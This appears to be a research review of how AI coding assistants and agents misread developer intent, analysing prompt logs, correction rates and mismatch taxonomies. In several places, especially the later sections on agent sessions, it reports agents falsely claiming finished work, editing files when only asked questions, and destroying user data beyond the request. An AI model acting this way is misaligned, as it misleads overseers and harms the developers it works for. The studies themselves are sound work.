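A comparison that treated the two names as equivalent would avoid this error, but it would also hide the fact that the developer who shortened the name wanted the code to look different. Similarly, a developer might rename `n` because the team does not allow single-letter variable names. These edits don't change the program's behaviour, but they reveal a preference that the tool did not follow, so an analyst who ignores all renaming will miss some mismatches with project conventions.

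Comparing structure can also mislead by showing a large difference between two versions that do the same job. For example, a developer might replace the loop that adds up the prices with Python's built-in `sum` function, which produces quite a different parse tree but the same total. Running both versions on the same tests would help, but Liang and colleagues had no tests for the files in DECODE.

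Even a perfect comparison of behaviour would show only that the program now admits 18-year-olds, not whether the developer wanted that from the start.

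## Repeated prompts and the information they lacked

Most of the edits in DECODE have no written request to compare them with. Requests are easier to find for Transform Code, a feature of Google's internal code editor. A developer selects some code and types an instruction, such as "add tests" or "fix", and the tool proposes an edit for the developer to accept or reject. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* that the average prompt is 37 characters long and that developers accept 68% of the proposed edits. Along with the prompt, the model receives the selected code and the relevant files.

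In *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an LLM's edit is not what the developer wanted. They used one month of logs from regular users in early 2025. Most of the prompts were about 15 words or fewer.

### Asking for the same edit again

Developers were about twice as likely to make another request after rejecting an edit (24.3%) as after accepting one (11.9%). After a rejection, they typed code themselves 33.5% of the time. After an acceptance, they next deleted something 32.9% of the time and typed 28.7% of the time. The deletions are harder to interpret because a developer may be removing part of the new code or old code that the edit made unnecessary.

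Nam and colleagues found that about 7% of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word. They counted a repeat only if it came within ten minutes and the selected code was similar, which should exclude most cases where a developer applied one instruction to several parts of a file. In a second count, the prompts were identical in about 22,000 (20%) of roughly 108,000 successive pairs. The two counts must cover different sets of requests, because 7% of 100,000 is only 7,000.

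The paper's abstract describes frequent re-prompting as a sign of "significant developer struggle in communicating intent". Repeating a prompt unchanged suggests that the developer was unhappy with the first edit, but it is weak evidence of why. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so repeating it is an easy way to get another attempt, and a developer who changes nothing may well think the prompt was clear. The log would also look the same if the developer had dismissed the first edit by accident.

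Nam and colleagues checked by hand about 130 pairs of differing prompts on the same code. Around half the pairs were for different tasks, such as "rename this" followed by "add null check". In the rest, developers tended to make only small changes, even though the tool's interface and documentation included instructions to add details and context. The researchers suggest an "economics of prompting", in which developers weigh the effort of writing a prompt against what they expect to gain.

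### Working backwards from the finished code

The repeats don't show what the developers wanted or what their prompts lacked. To find out, the researchers used a counterfactual method, which looks for a different prompt that would have produced the right edit:

1. Find a request with an unsatisfactory result, using an identical repeat as the sign.
2. Take a snapshot of the code 30 minutes later and treat it as the result the developer wanted.
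3. Give a language model the original prompt, the surrounding code, the tool's edit and the wanted edit. Ask it what the prompt lacked and have it write a better one.
4. Run Transform Code on the new prompt.
5. If the tool now produces the wanted edit, compare the two prompts. Whatever the new prompt adds is a candidate for the missing information.

The logs yielded 496 candidates. Two of the researchers reviewed them and kept 107, rejecting the others mainly because the later code included changes unrelated to the request. They added 52 cases in which a developer had submitted the edit they wanted through the tool's feedback feature. They then set some cases aside for a later test and excluded requests for documentation or simple renaming, because dissatisfaction with those edits is partly a matter of taste. This left 72 cases to analyse. The study therefore provides little evidence about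 naming preferences, which are a common reason for editing accepted completions.

The new prompts produced the wanted edit in 43 of the 72 cases (59.72%). In some of the others, no short prompt would have worked, for example when the developer wanted dozens of imports that followed no clear pattern. Sometimes the model couldn't make the edit. In some cases, the edit the tool made from the new prompt was better than the developer's final code, so the developer might have accepted it if they had seen it.

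One of the prompts was just "simplify". The developer had selected nested loops that found the smallest and largest of a set of values. The paper hides the names of Google's functions, so this is an invented version of the case, using prices from the online shop:

```
# Original code
for order in orders:
    for price in order:
        if price < lowest:
            lowest = price
        if price > highest:
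            highest = price

# The tool's edit
prices = [price for order in orders for price in order]
lowest, highest = min(prices), max(prices)

# The developer's later version
for order in orders:
    for price in order:
        lowest = min(lowest, price)
        highest = max(highest, price)
```

Both edits simplify the code. The tool's edit is shorter, but it first copies every price into a new list, which could be slow with many orders. The developer's version keeps the loops and avoids the copy. According to the language model's analysis, the prompt should have specified the method. The model's improved prompt specified two named functions to use inside the existing loops.

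It's less clear whether the tool misread the developer's intent, because the developer may have had no preference until they saw the shorter version. The language model's report ends with the question of whether the developer wants to keep the loop structure or would accept a different approach. Nobody asked the developer this, though the answer would have helped to settle whether the tool misread them.

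### Five kinds of missing information

Three of the researchers then used the language model's explanations to classify what each of the 72 prompts lacked, giving each prompt up to two labels.

| Missing information | Cases | What the prompt leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifics | 28 | A name, value, type or function to use | "fill result vector" doesn't give the vector's type |
| Plan of operation | 28 | How to make the change, or which edge cases to handle | "replace with read -r-p" doesn't explain how to store the user's input |
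| Location or scope | 6 | Where to make the change, or how much to change | "surround values with #" doesn't make clear that it applies to every function call in the selected lines |
| Codebase context | 11 | Facts about the wider project | A request to add a library gives neither its path nor the build rule that needs it |
| Intent | 12 | The goal, or the kind of edit wanted | "make it simpler" doesn't mention that the existing logic has to stay |

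The last category covers only the 12 prompts whose purpose was unclear. In most cases, then, the researchers could tell what the developer was trying to do, and the problem was in the details or the method. They judged another five prompts satisfactory as written.

These counts describe only failed requests. Developers accept about two thirds of Transform Code's edits, and prompts average only 37 characters, so most of the successful ones must leave out specifics and plans too. "Fill result vector" works if the tool chooses the type the developer had in mind. Nam and colleagues similarly note that vague requests can succeed when the most likely edit is the desired one. To find out which omissions are risky, they would have needed to classify a sample of successful prompts in the same way.

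### Other reasons a new prompt might work

The 30-minute wait gives developers time to finish the edit, but also to change their minds. If the developer at the online shop had moved the most recent buyers to the top by then, a reviewer would probably discard the case as unrelated to the request. But a developer who switched to surnames only after seeing the page would appear to have corrected a misreading, so the case would pass review.

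The 52 edits that developers submitted themselves are better evidence, because each was a deliberate response to the tool's edit. They still need checking, since Tabachnyk and colleagues, who used similar submissions to train the model, had to remove some that contained unrelated changes. The results for the 72 cases combine the submitted edits with the snapshots, so they don't show whether the two sources indicate the same kinds of missing information.

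The snapshots have another weakness. The study used identical repeated prompts to find unsatisfactory edits, but sometimes the repeat may have worked. The developer would then have accepted the second edit, and the snapshot would contain code that the tool had produced from the supposedly inadequate prompt. In such cases, the prompt wasn't missing anything the tool strictly needed. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

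A new prompt might succeed just because it gives the model another attempt. It might also be easier to follow, or contain so much of the solution that the model has little left to work out. The improved version of "simplify" nearly dictates the code, and the language model that wrote this prompt could do so only because it had seen the answer. A fairer test would run the original prompt several times, along with a longer version that adds no information. If both did much worse than the improved prompt, the added information would be the likely reason for its success. A controlled experiment that removes one known requirement at a time would be better still.

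*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separated information from phrasing in 1,749 prompts written by beginning students and found that information mattered more. Beginners may differ from Google's engineers in this respect, but the result makes it less likely that better wording explains most of the 43 successes.

### Recovering missing details from nearby code

The counterfactual method needs the finished code, so it can't help a developer who doesn't have a good edit yet. Nam and colleagues therefore built AutoPrompter, which tries to fill in the missing information without access to the edit the developer wants. It takes the original prompt, the tool's unsatisfactory edit, the surrounding code and the five categories, and writes several prompts with more detail. For example, it turned "pass this in as an argument" into an instruction that named both the variable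 and the function. When a developer asked for default values for all members of a class, it specified zero for numbers and an empty list for vectors.

The researchers tested AutoPrompter on the 33 unsatisfactory requests that remained from the cases they had set aside. Its prompts led to the wanted edit in 9 of them (27%). When AutoPrompter could see the wanted edit, it succeeded in about 37%, so the 27% was nearly three quarters of what seemed possible with this approach. A similar procedure had given 60% on the earlier 72 cases. The samples are small, but the 60% may be too optimistic.

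The abstract reports a 27% improvement in correctness. This means that AutoPrompter repaired 27% of a set of failed edits, not that it would make Transform Code correct 27% more often. The test included only edits that were originally wrong, so a new prompt could not lower correctness. In everyday use, AutoPrompter would also rewrite prompts that already worked, and might make some of them worse.

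Part of the gain came from knowing that the first edit had failed. AutoPrompter did best when the researchers ran all its prompts and chose the one whose edit differed most from the rejected one. When AutoPrompter had to choose a prompt without running any of them, the success rate was about 17%. A rejection can therefore be useful even if nobody knows the reason for it, because it rules out one interpretation.

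Still, AutoPrompter's successes suggest that the surrounding code contained some of the information developers left out of their prompts. *EditBench* (2026), a set of 545 test problems based on real editing instructions, likewise includes problems that depend on the surrounding code. It seems a little unfair to call a developer's prompt deficient when the tool could have found the missing information there.

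Further training can also close some of the gap. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that Transform Code sometimes made unrelated edits or deleted code that developers were still working on. They think this happened because the model had learned from finished, reviewed code, while developers use the tool mid-task. After further training on 400 of the edits that developers had recorded after rejecting a suggestion, the model's acceptance rate rose from 55% to 63% in a randomised test.

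A developer could have prevented some of those deletions by adding "leave my unfinished lines alone" to every prompt. The counterfactual method would have identified that instruction as missing information. But the instruction was unnecessary with the better model, so what counts as missing from a prompt depends partly on the tool.

### Missing context in conversations with ChatGPT

The information a prompt needs also depends on what the tool has access to. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee, 2025) studied 433 ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked in GitHub issues. The developers used ChatGPT in a web browser, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it had only the project information they gave it.

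The researchers read the prompts and looked for four "knowledge gaps". *Missing context* means the prompt lacks background such as the developer's goal, earlier attempts, code or error messages. *Missing specification* means it lacks a technical detail such as the programming language or a software version. *Unclear instructions* are vague or hard to understand, and *multiple context* means the developer mixes several problems in one conversation.

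Missing context was by far the most common gap, affecting 339 of the 441 prompts that had any gap. At Google, only 11 of the 72 prompts lacked codebase context. The categories don't match exactly, since Ehsani and colleagues count an unstated goal as missing context, but much of the difference probably comes from the tools. Transform Code receives the relevant files automatically, while ChatGPT users had to paste them in. One developer asked how to make a Python library "suspend-aware" without explaining what the library did or what it was built on, and ChatGPT responded with functions that did not exist.

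Unlike the Google study, this one includes successful cases for comparison, although its measure of success is crude. Ehsani and colleagues assumed that a conversation had helped if the issue was closed and hadn't if it was still open. They found gaps in 44.6% of the prompts linked to open issues and 12.6% of those linked to closed ones. Developers also supplied the missing context by the end of the conversation more often when the issue was closed (25 of 56 cases) than when it was open (17 of 89). In one closed case, a developer who wanted to merge rows from different database tables got a poor answer, added the table's structure in the next prompt, and got the code they needed.

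An issue can stay open for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, such as a shortage of volunteers. A bug's difficulty is a more serious problem for the comparison, because a hard bug takes more context to explain and is less likely to get fixed. The researchers tried to predict whether an issue was closed from measurable features of the prompts, such as the number of code snippets, error messages and misspellings. Their model was right 62% of the time, compared with 60.5% for always guessing "closed", because 262 of the 433 conversations came from closed issues.

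*What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, used a better measure. It examined 686 conversations for signs that developers had found them useful, such as positive comments or later code changes based on ChatGPT's suggestions, and classified 62% as helpful. ChatGPT did better on simple, well-defined issues than on those that required deep knowledge of a project, which could be because the latter were harder or because the prompts lacked context. In the unhelpful conversations, the most common faults in ChatGPT's answers were incorrect and incomplete information, which a fuller prompt would not necessarily have prevented.

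## Corrections in conversations with coding assistants

Follow-up messages can be clearer evidence of misread intent than rejected completions. Correction rates differ widely, however, between two large collections of conversations from 2026. In one, about 7% of developers' messages corrected code that ran but missed their intent. In the other, developers objected to a coding agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. Comparing these figures requires a clear distinction between corrections and other follow-up messages.

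### Repair, refinement and changed goals

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an assistant for a page that lists the customers sorted by name. After the assistant builds the page, the developer's reply is a *repair* if they say that the result is not what they asked for or meant, and a *refinement* if they accept the result and add a detail. The reply is a *failure report* if they say that the code doesn't work, a *changed goal* if they replace something they had asked for, and a *new task* if they leave the page as it is and move on to other work.

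| Follow-up | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I meant surname, not first name." | Repair | The developer explains what the request meant |
| "Leave out closed accounts." | Undecidable: refinement or repair | The developer may have only just thought of this, or may have assumed that "customers" meant current ones |
| "The order looks wrong." | Undecidable: failure report or repair | The sort may be broken, or it may work but use the wrong name |
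| "Put the most recent buyers first instead." | Changed goal | The developer replaces the order they had asked for |
| "Now make the same page for suppliers." | New task | The developer wants a different page |

An analyst with access to the code could settle the complaint about the order by checking how the page sorts, but only the developer knows whether they had expected the page to leave out closed accounts. Real messages can be even shorter. *Programming by Chat* quotes one that reads "sans tiret", French for "without a hyphen". The developer may have wanted no hyphen from the start, or may have disliked the hyphen on seeing it.

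### Corrections in editor chats

*Programming by Chat* covers 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in GitHub Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor. The sessions come from 899 developers who used SpecStory, which saves chats as files in the project, and put those files in public repositories. About two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, so the findings may not apply to teams in companies.

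The researchers read samples of messages and revised their list of categories over four rounds, ending with 20. GPT-5 mini then labelled every message, using the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest response as context. A message could have several labels.

Only 5.86% of messages asked for something new, while 24.84% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code (*iterative modification*). Messages that redirected the assistant when its code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted (*alignment correction*) made up 7.21%, a little under one for every two sessions.

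Of the alignment corrections, 43% were also iterative modifications. A developer who writes "No, sort by surname" is objecting to the code and asking for a change to it. About 3% of all messages therefore have both labels, and about 22% are modifications without a correction. This 22% includes refinements and changed goals. One developer, for example, asked to go back to a software library called cmdliner. Another had added a field to one part of the system and wanted the assistant to update the rest. Neither request shows that the assistant had misunderstood anything.

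To check the model's labels, two researchers independently labelled 400 messages, 20 for each category. Their agreement averaged 0.669 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their differences and compared the model's labels with the agreed labels. On average, about 77% of the labels the model gave were correct, and it gave 85% of the labels it should have. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, averaged 0.802 out of 1.

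These averages cover all 20 categories, and alignment corrections may be harder to label than most because the label depends on what the developer meant. The model gave this label to 8.40% of later messages but only 0.73% of opening ones, which is reassuring because opening messages rarely have anything to correct. Some of the opening messages it labeled may be real corrections, since developers often started a new session to continue the same task.

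An alignment correction can point to a violated instruction rather than misread intent. One developer, for example, had already written preferences in a file and asked why the assistant wasn't following them.

Other misreadings probably appear among the failure reports, which made up 24% of messages. Many of these contain an error log or describe a symptom, such as "table doesn't update until I refresh". The code behind that message may be faulty, or it may do what the request described if the developer expected automatic updates but never mentioned them. The researchers note that descriptions of symptoms often introduce requirements that developers had not stated before.

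The count also misses many silent rejections and corrections by hand, because SpecStory doesn't reliably record whether a developer accepted or rejected an edit.

### Pushback against coding agents

*Programming by Chat* excludes command-line agents, such as Claude Code, because they work more independently and their logs mix the developer's messages with output from other programs. A separate public dataset covers these agents. Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from developers who use Entire, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents alongside the code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

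A language model labeled each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these, and the first three count as pushback. Developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts to Claude Code. The figure rises to 50.2% if it includes the times they interrupted the agent while it was working.

In one session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the developer replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken. In another, a developer asked the agent to update the project's README, but the agent began running installation commands. The developer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

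The labels are fairly rough. For the dataset's first version, published in April 2026, the researchers compared the model's labels with 100 that two people had agreed on. The model correctly judged whether a message was pushback in 79 cases. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but if they all went one way, the true figure could be as low as 25% or as high as 67% at this error rate. The researchers warn against taking the labels at face value.

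Pushback was most common, at 74%, among prompts about user interfaces and among those about errors in version-control data. Developers can easily see that a layout looks wrong, even if it is hard to describe fully in advance. However, the researchers grouped prompts by wording, so a group of debugging messages would naturally contain many complaints.

The dataset also shows that 59.4% of all the lines agents wrote survived into the developers' commits, the saved versions of a project. The rest includes lines that the agent itself later rewrote, so developers didn't reject all of it. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 30 of them, and the developer deletes 10 lines before committing. The agent has written 130 lines and 90 survive, which is 69%, even though the developer kept 90% of the finished code.

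The figure may also be too high as a measure of success. If a developer abandons the agent's work and commits nothing, the session doesn't enter the dataset.

Some writers still quote the April version, which gives lower figures: 39% for pushback, 44% including interruptions, and 44.3% for surviving code. The September version has more than three times as many sessions and draws on 707 repositories instead of 205, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the two versions don't follow the same developers over time. The greater share of other agents may help explain why more code survived, but it can't explain the rise in pushback, because the pushback figures cover only Claude Code.

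Pushback and code survival both rose between the two versions. If they were good measures of how well agents understood developers, one would expect pushback to fall as more code survived.

### Why 7% and 46% are compatible

The two rates cover different acts. Pushback includes failure reports, which *Programming by Chat* puts in a separate category. Adding those reports to the alignment corrections would bring that paper's figure to 31%, or less if some messages have both labels.

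Pushback also includes some messages in which developers change their goals. The labelling instructions published in April treat "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, although the developer is withdrawing their own request. *Programming by Chat* would probably count such a message as a modification.

Of the five follow-ups about the customer page, only "I meant surname, not first name" is clearly an alignment correction. The pushback label would probably also cover "The order looks wrong" and "Put the most recent buyers first instead". The rate would then be 20% if we count alignment corrections and 60% if we count pushback.

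The tools also differ. A single prompt to a coding agent can start a long series of edits and commands, so the developer has more to object to when the agent finishes. The remaining gap between 31% and 46% could come from this difference in tools, from the changed goals, or from labelling errors.

Neither figure measures how often assistants misread intent. The 46% includes bugs and changes of mind. Even for editor chats, 7% could be too low, because some misreadings appear as failure reports, or too high, because some alignment corrections concern instructions the assistant ignored.

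### Questions and interruptions

An agent could avoid some corrections by asking before it acts. In the Entire sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response to it, and developers interrupted it somewhat more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, which they did in roughly 5% to 9% of turns.

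Interruptions were no more common in the Entire sessions than in Anthropic's data, so the results differ mainly in how often the agent asked questions. The most likely reason is that the two studies counted questions differently. The Entire figure counts uses of a Claude Code feature that shows the developer a question with a set of possible answers, so it would miss questions the agent wrote at the end of its response.

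Anthropic appears to have used a broader definition. It had Claude identify and group the agent's reasons for stopping. In 35% of cases the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results. Other stops were requests for passwords or for permission to act. Only 13% were attempts to clarify a vague or incomplete request, the kind of question most likely to prevent a misreading.

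The studies also cover different users. Anthropic sampled sessions from all interactive users of Claude Code, whereas the Entire sessions come from early adopters who share their logs publicly. About 16% of the Entire sessions come from Entire's own repository. An agent has less reason to ask questions when a developer writes detailed requests, but neither study shows whether Entire's users write such requests.

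Anthropic also examined 500,000 interruptions, and its results suggest that an interruption is weak evidence of misread intent. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the user changed the requirements. Claude assigned these reasons too, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking them against the conversations.

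The interruption rate also depends on how people supervise the agent. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent act without asking for approval, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad edit before it happens, so has less need to interrupt. The higher rate among experienced users may therefore reflect how they supervise the agent rather than an increase in misreadings.

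Developers sometimes interrupt before there is any code to reject. In the Entire sessions, 14.7% of interruptions came just as the agent finished a plan and before it carried the plan out, although this step made up only 0.1% of the agent's actions. A developer who spots a misreading in the plan can correct it at once, and an analyst who studied only code edits would miss that correction.

### When the goal changes

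A long conversation isn't necessarily a series of corrections. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) presents CodeChat, a collection of conversations in which ChatGPT models wrote code for users of a public chatbot. Its August 2026 revision contains 587,568 conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. In 81% of them, the user sent only one prompt. These users may have been satisfied or may have given up, and the log looks the same either way.

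To find out why some conversations continue, Zhong and colleagues read 383 conversations about automating business tools, the topic with the longest conversations. They labelled the reason for each follow-up prompt and counted every run of three consecutive reasons. The most common run, at 16.0%, was three moves in a row to a different problem. Three erroneous responses in a row made up only 1.9%.

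Zhong and colleagues describe these moves as shifts in the user's intent. But their category includes switching to a different problem within one conversation, so many of the moves are probably new tasks. A user who gets a working spreadsheet formula and then asks for a marketing email hasn't changed their mind about the formula. Long conversations also contribute many overlapping runs of three, so a few people who used one chat for everything could account for much of the 16.0%.

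The same study shows that code can improve without an explicit correction. The researchers examined another 383 cases in which one response contained a syntax error, a mistake that prevents code from running, and the next did not. The user had pointed out a mistake and asked for a fix in only 23% of these cases. Other users had asked a question, added instructions or requested the full program, and 3% had moved to a different goal. An analyst who compared only the two versions of the code might assume that the user had complained about the error.

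Asking developers beforehand what they want would help to distinguish a repair from a changed goal. Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*. Computer science students built a web application over four months in the winter of 2023–24, with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4. Before each conversation, they had to choose an intention, such as generating code, debugging or asking about the programming language, and they could change it only by starting a new conversation.

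Two of the researchers later read 135 conversations and judged the purpose of each prompt. Only 38.5% of the conversations matched the stated intention throughout. In the rest, the first mismatch usually came at the second prompt, just after the student had seen an answer.

These intentions are types of activity, so a student can still want the same program when there is a mismatch. A student who asks for a login page and then asks what one of its lines means has moved from generating code to learning about the language, but still wants the same login page. Such questions about the language made up about 46% of the mismatched prompts, more than any other type.

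In about a quarter of the conversations, even the first prompt didn't match the student's stated intention, before the chatbot had produced anything that could change the student's mind. Wittig and colleagues think that developers early in their careers may struggle to decide in advance what they want from the model. Some students may also have picked any plausible option just to reach the chatbot. Researchers who ask developers for their intent beforehand would therefore need to check that the answers are reliable before using them to identify misreadings.

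## Kinds and causes of mismatch in agent sessions

Tang and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to separate misread intent from the other reasons developers object to an agent's work. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026.

About 60% of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest used command-line agents, mostly Claude Code. All the editor sessions come from SpecStory, the source of the chats in *Programming by Chat*. Most of the command-line sessions come from an early version of the Entire collection, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) present in *SWE-chat*.

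Both sources largely miss private company projects, and the SpecStory projects also tend to be new. In *Programming by Chat*, 90.8% of the repositories dated from 2025 or later, and the median repository had 15 commits. Projects that young have few conventions for an agent to break, so agents probably break conventions more often in established codebases.

### How the researchers found the mismatches

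Tang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.4 in three passes. In the first, the model read each session as a whole and extracted *episodes*, in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer then objected. The model had to support each episode with quotes from the conversation.

This produced 29,896 episodes. In the second pass, the model compared each episode with its quotations and discarded 13,778 as unsound, leaving 16,118. About 36% of the discarded episodes recorded the agent as failing to do something that it might have done outside the visible log. Another 20%, or about 2,700, were labeled as misread intent although no developer had objected, so the label rested only on the model's inference about what the developer wanted. The final data contains about 4,300 misreadings, so researchers who use a language model to find misread intent without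 a similar check could overcount it badly.

Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine mismatches. In the third pass, the model labelled the form and cause of each episode. Two researchers agreed on labels for a sample of 100 episodes, and the model's labels matched theirs in 84% of cases for form but only 72% for cause. Before discussing their answers, the researchers had agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The shares of different causes are therefore much less precise than the two decimal places they are reported to.

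The study leaves out silent fixes, which may be common. Baumann and colleagues found that developers deleted 29.8% of agent-written lines before committing their code, and developers can delete lines without sending a message. Tang and colleagues expect some problems to be missed more often than others, because a developer is more likely to complain when the agent breaks an instruction than when it leaves a small bug that is easy to fix by hand. The share of misreadings missed may be somewhere in between, since a developer can also correct one with what looks like a new request.

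### Seven forms of mismatch

| Form | All episodes | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | The developer wants a minimal change to one database column, and the agent builds a full migration process |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | The developer asks for pagination, and the agent builds infinite scroll |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | The agent reports that all ten parts of a task are complete, and the developer immediately gets a database error |
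| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | The agent writes a test that expects 1961 from a function that returns 1936 |
| Wrong project diagnosis | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | The agent blames a failed build on old settings, but the errors are in the project's own files |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format |
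| Execution error | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | The agent joins two commands with a symbol that the developer's command line doesn't accept |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

Tang and colleagues call an instruction violation a *constraint violation*. This should be the easiest form of mismatch to recognise, since the log contains both the instruction and the breach, but one of their main examples may not fit the label. A developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud settings in a way that destroyed existing user data. It then proposed changes that would have deleted the user database again. According to the summary of the episode, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible, but the judge was told to use the label only when the developer had stated the instruction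 literally. The first deletion, at least, looks more like a failure to respect an unstated requirement. This example doesn't show how many of the other violations are similar.

Counts of developer objections may also miss violations in which an agent skips a required step, because the developer may not notice the omission. In the controlled tests of *Harness-IF* (2026), 77.1% of rule failures involved rules that required an action or a minimum, and 20.8% involved rules that forbade an action or set a limit.

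Inaccurate self-reporting can hide other mismatches in the same way. A developer who believes all ten parts of a task are complete has less reason to check whether the agent understood them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with logs of their actions instead of relying on developers' complaints. This can show that an agent never ran the tests it reported running, but not that it built the wrong kind of pagination.

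In a wrong project diagnosis, the agent misunderstands the code or the system rather than the developer. The judge attributed 41% of these episodes to the agent acting before it had looked at enough of the project. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents, where false premises caused 30.7% of the decisive errors. In one run, the agent saw a message that the program `sudo` was not installed and concluded that it lacked permission for the operation.

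Misread intent was more than twice as common as wrong project diagnosis in Tang and colleagues' data. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), however, used a benchmark that describes each task in detail and found that agents' claims about the code were more than twice as likely to be wrong as their claims about the task. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one study counted developers' objections and the other counted agents' claims. Still, they fit the idea that agents misread intent mainly when the request leaves them something to guess.

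Bug reports provide some independent support for the other forms of mismatch. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) traces 547 failures from GitHub issue trackers to poor instruction following, poor understanding of the environment, and a tendency to prioritize appearing successful. These causes correspond fairly closely to constraint violation, wrong project diagnosis and inaccurate self-reporting.

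### What the judge could say about causes

The judge gave most episodes one cause and about 6% of them two.

| Cause | Share of episodes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | The instruction was clear, and no more specific cause fits |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | The log doesn't reveal the cause |
| Underspecified request | 15.36% | The request left room for interpretation, and the agent chose wrongly |
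| Premature action | 11.11% | The agent acted before gathering enough information about the project |
| Scope overreach | 9.47% | The agent understood the request but did more |
| Context loss | 4.30% | The agent contradicted something established earlier in the conversation |
| Default override | 2.44% | The agent followed its usual practice against a stated preference |

The most common cause, failure to follow a clear instruction, explains very little. The judge assigned it to 74% of constraint violations, where it mostly restates that the agent broke an instruction.

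The cause was impossible to determine for about half of the faulty implementations and nearly half of the inaccurate reports. For example, a conversation may show that a page still doesn't update but not include the code that would explain why. Tang and colleagues suggest adding snapshots of the project to the logs, which would help explain bugs but wouldn't clarify ambiguous requests.

### How many mismatches come from underspecified requests?

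The judge traced 44.10% of misread-intent episodes to an underspecified request. Misread intent appears in 26.95% of all episodes, so misreadings traced to underspecified requests make up about 12% of all episodes (0.4410 × 0.2695), or roughly 1,900.

In one case, the developer of a page of memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually.

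But the developer never said that infinite scroll was wrong. Tang and colleagues reasonably infer from the question that the developer probably expected page controls. The developer may instead have had no particular design in mind and not realised that the page would load more memes.

A bigger problem with the 12% is that the judge's instructions give almost the same definition for misread intent, which is a form of mismatch, and an underspecified request, which is a cause. They define misread intent as a case in which the request left room for interpretation and the agent interpreted it incorrectly. Taken literally, the definitions mean that every misreading is caused by an underspecified request, yet the judge assigned that cause to fewer than half of them.

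One likely reason is that the judge was instructed to prefer a single cause. If an agent misread a vague request and also did too much, the judge may have labeled the cause as scope overreach and left out the vagueness. The researchers also had the judge label each aspect of 500 episodes separately, and only 61% of its labels for cause matched the originals. They attribute this to the close connection between what went wrong and why.

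The 12% is therefore better read as a low estimate. If every misreading involved an underspecified request, as the definition implies, the share would be 27%. Labelling errors could change either figure. But even at 27%, almost three quarters of the episodes have no misread-intent label, so most of the objections in this data are about something else.

### When a question becomes an edit

Misreading and overreach often occur together. The judge found misread intent in 39.29% of overreach episodes, which is about 4% of all episodes.

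In the slide example, the developer asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer hadn't asked for a change and wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. If the agent had only explained the format, its misunderstanding would have done no harm.

Lim and Neo (2026) tested this behaviour directly in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and had a language model continue each one as the developer, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

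These figures include changes to comments and documents. A person who checked ten cases disagreed with the automated judge on three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documents. The figures therefore overstate how often agents changed working code, but the difference between the models is still large.

In one case, Kimi K3's reasoning included the line "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and the model then edited a file. The guess was plausible because developers do phrase requests as questions, such as "Could we paginate?" An agent that only answered questions would have replied "yes" without adding pagination.

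A clear statement of what the agent may do can reduce overreach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of harmless tasks in which Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed that statement from the prompt. Some overreach therefore depends on what the request omits, even when the judge would attribute it to the agent doing too much.

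### Editor and command-line sessions

Tang and colleagues conclude that command-line sessions are more prone to constraint violations, which made up about half of the episodes in those sessions and a third of those in editors. Underspecified requests were a more common cause in editors (17.65%) than on the command line (11.15%).

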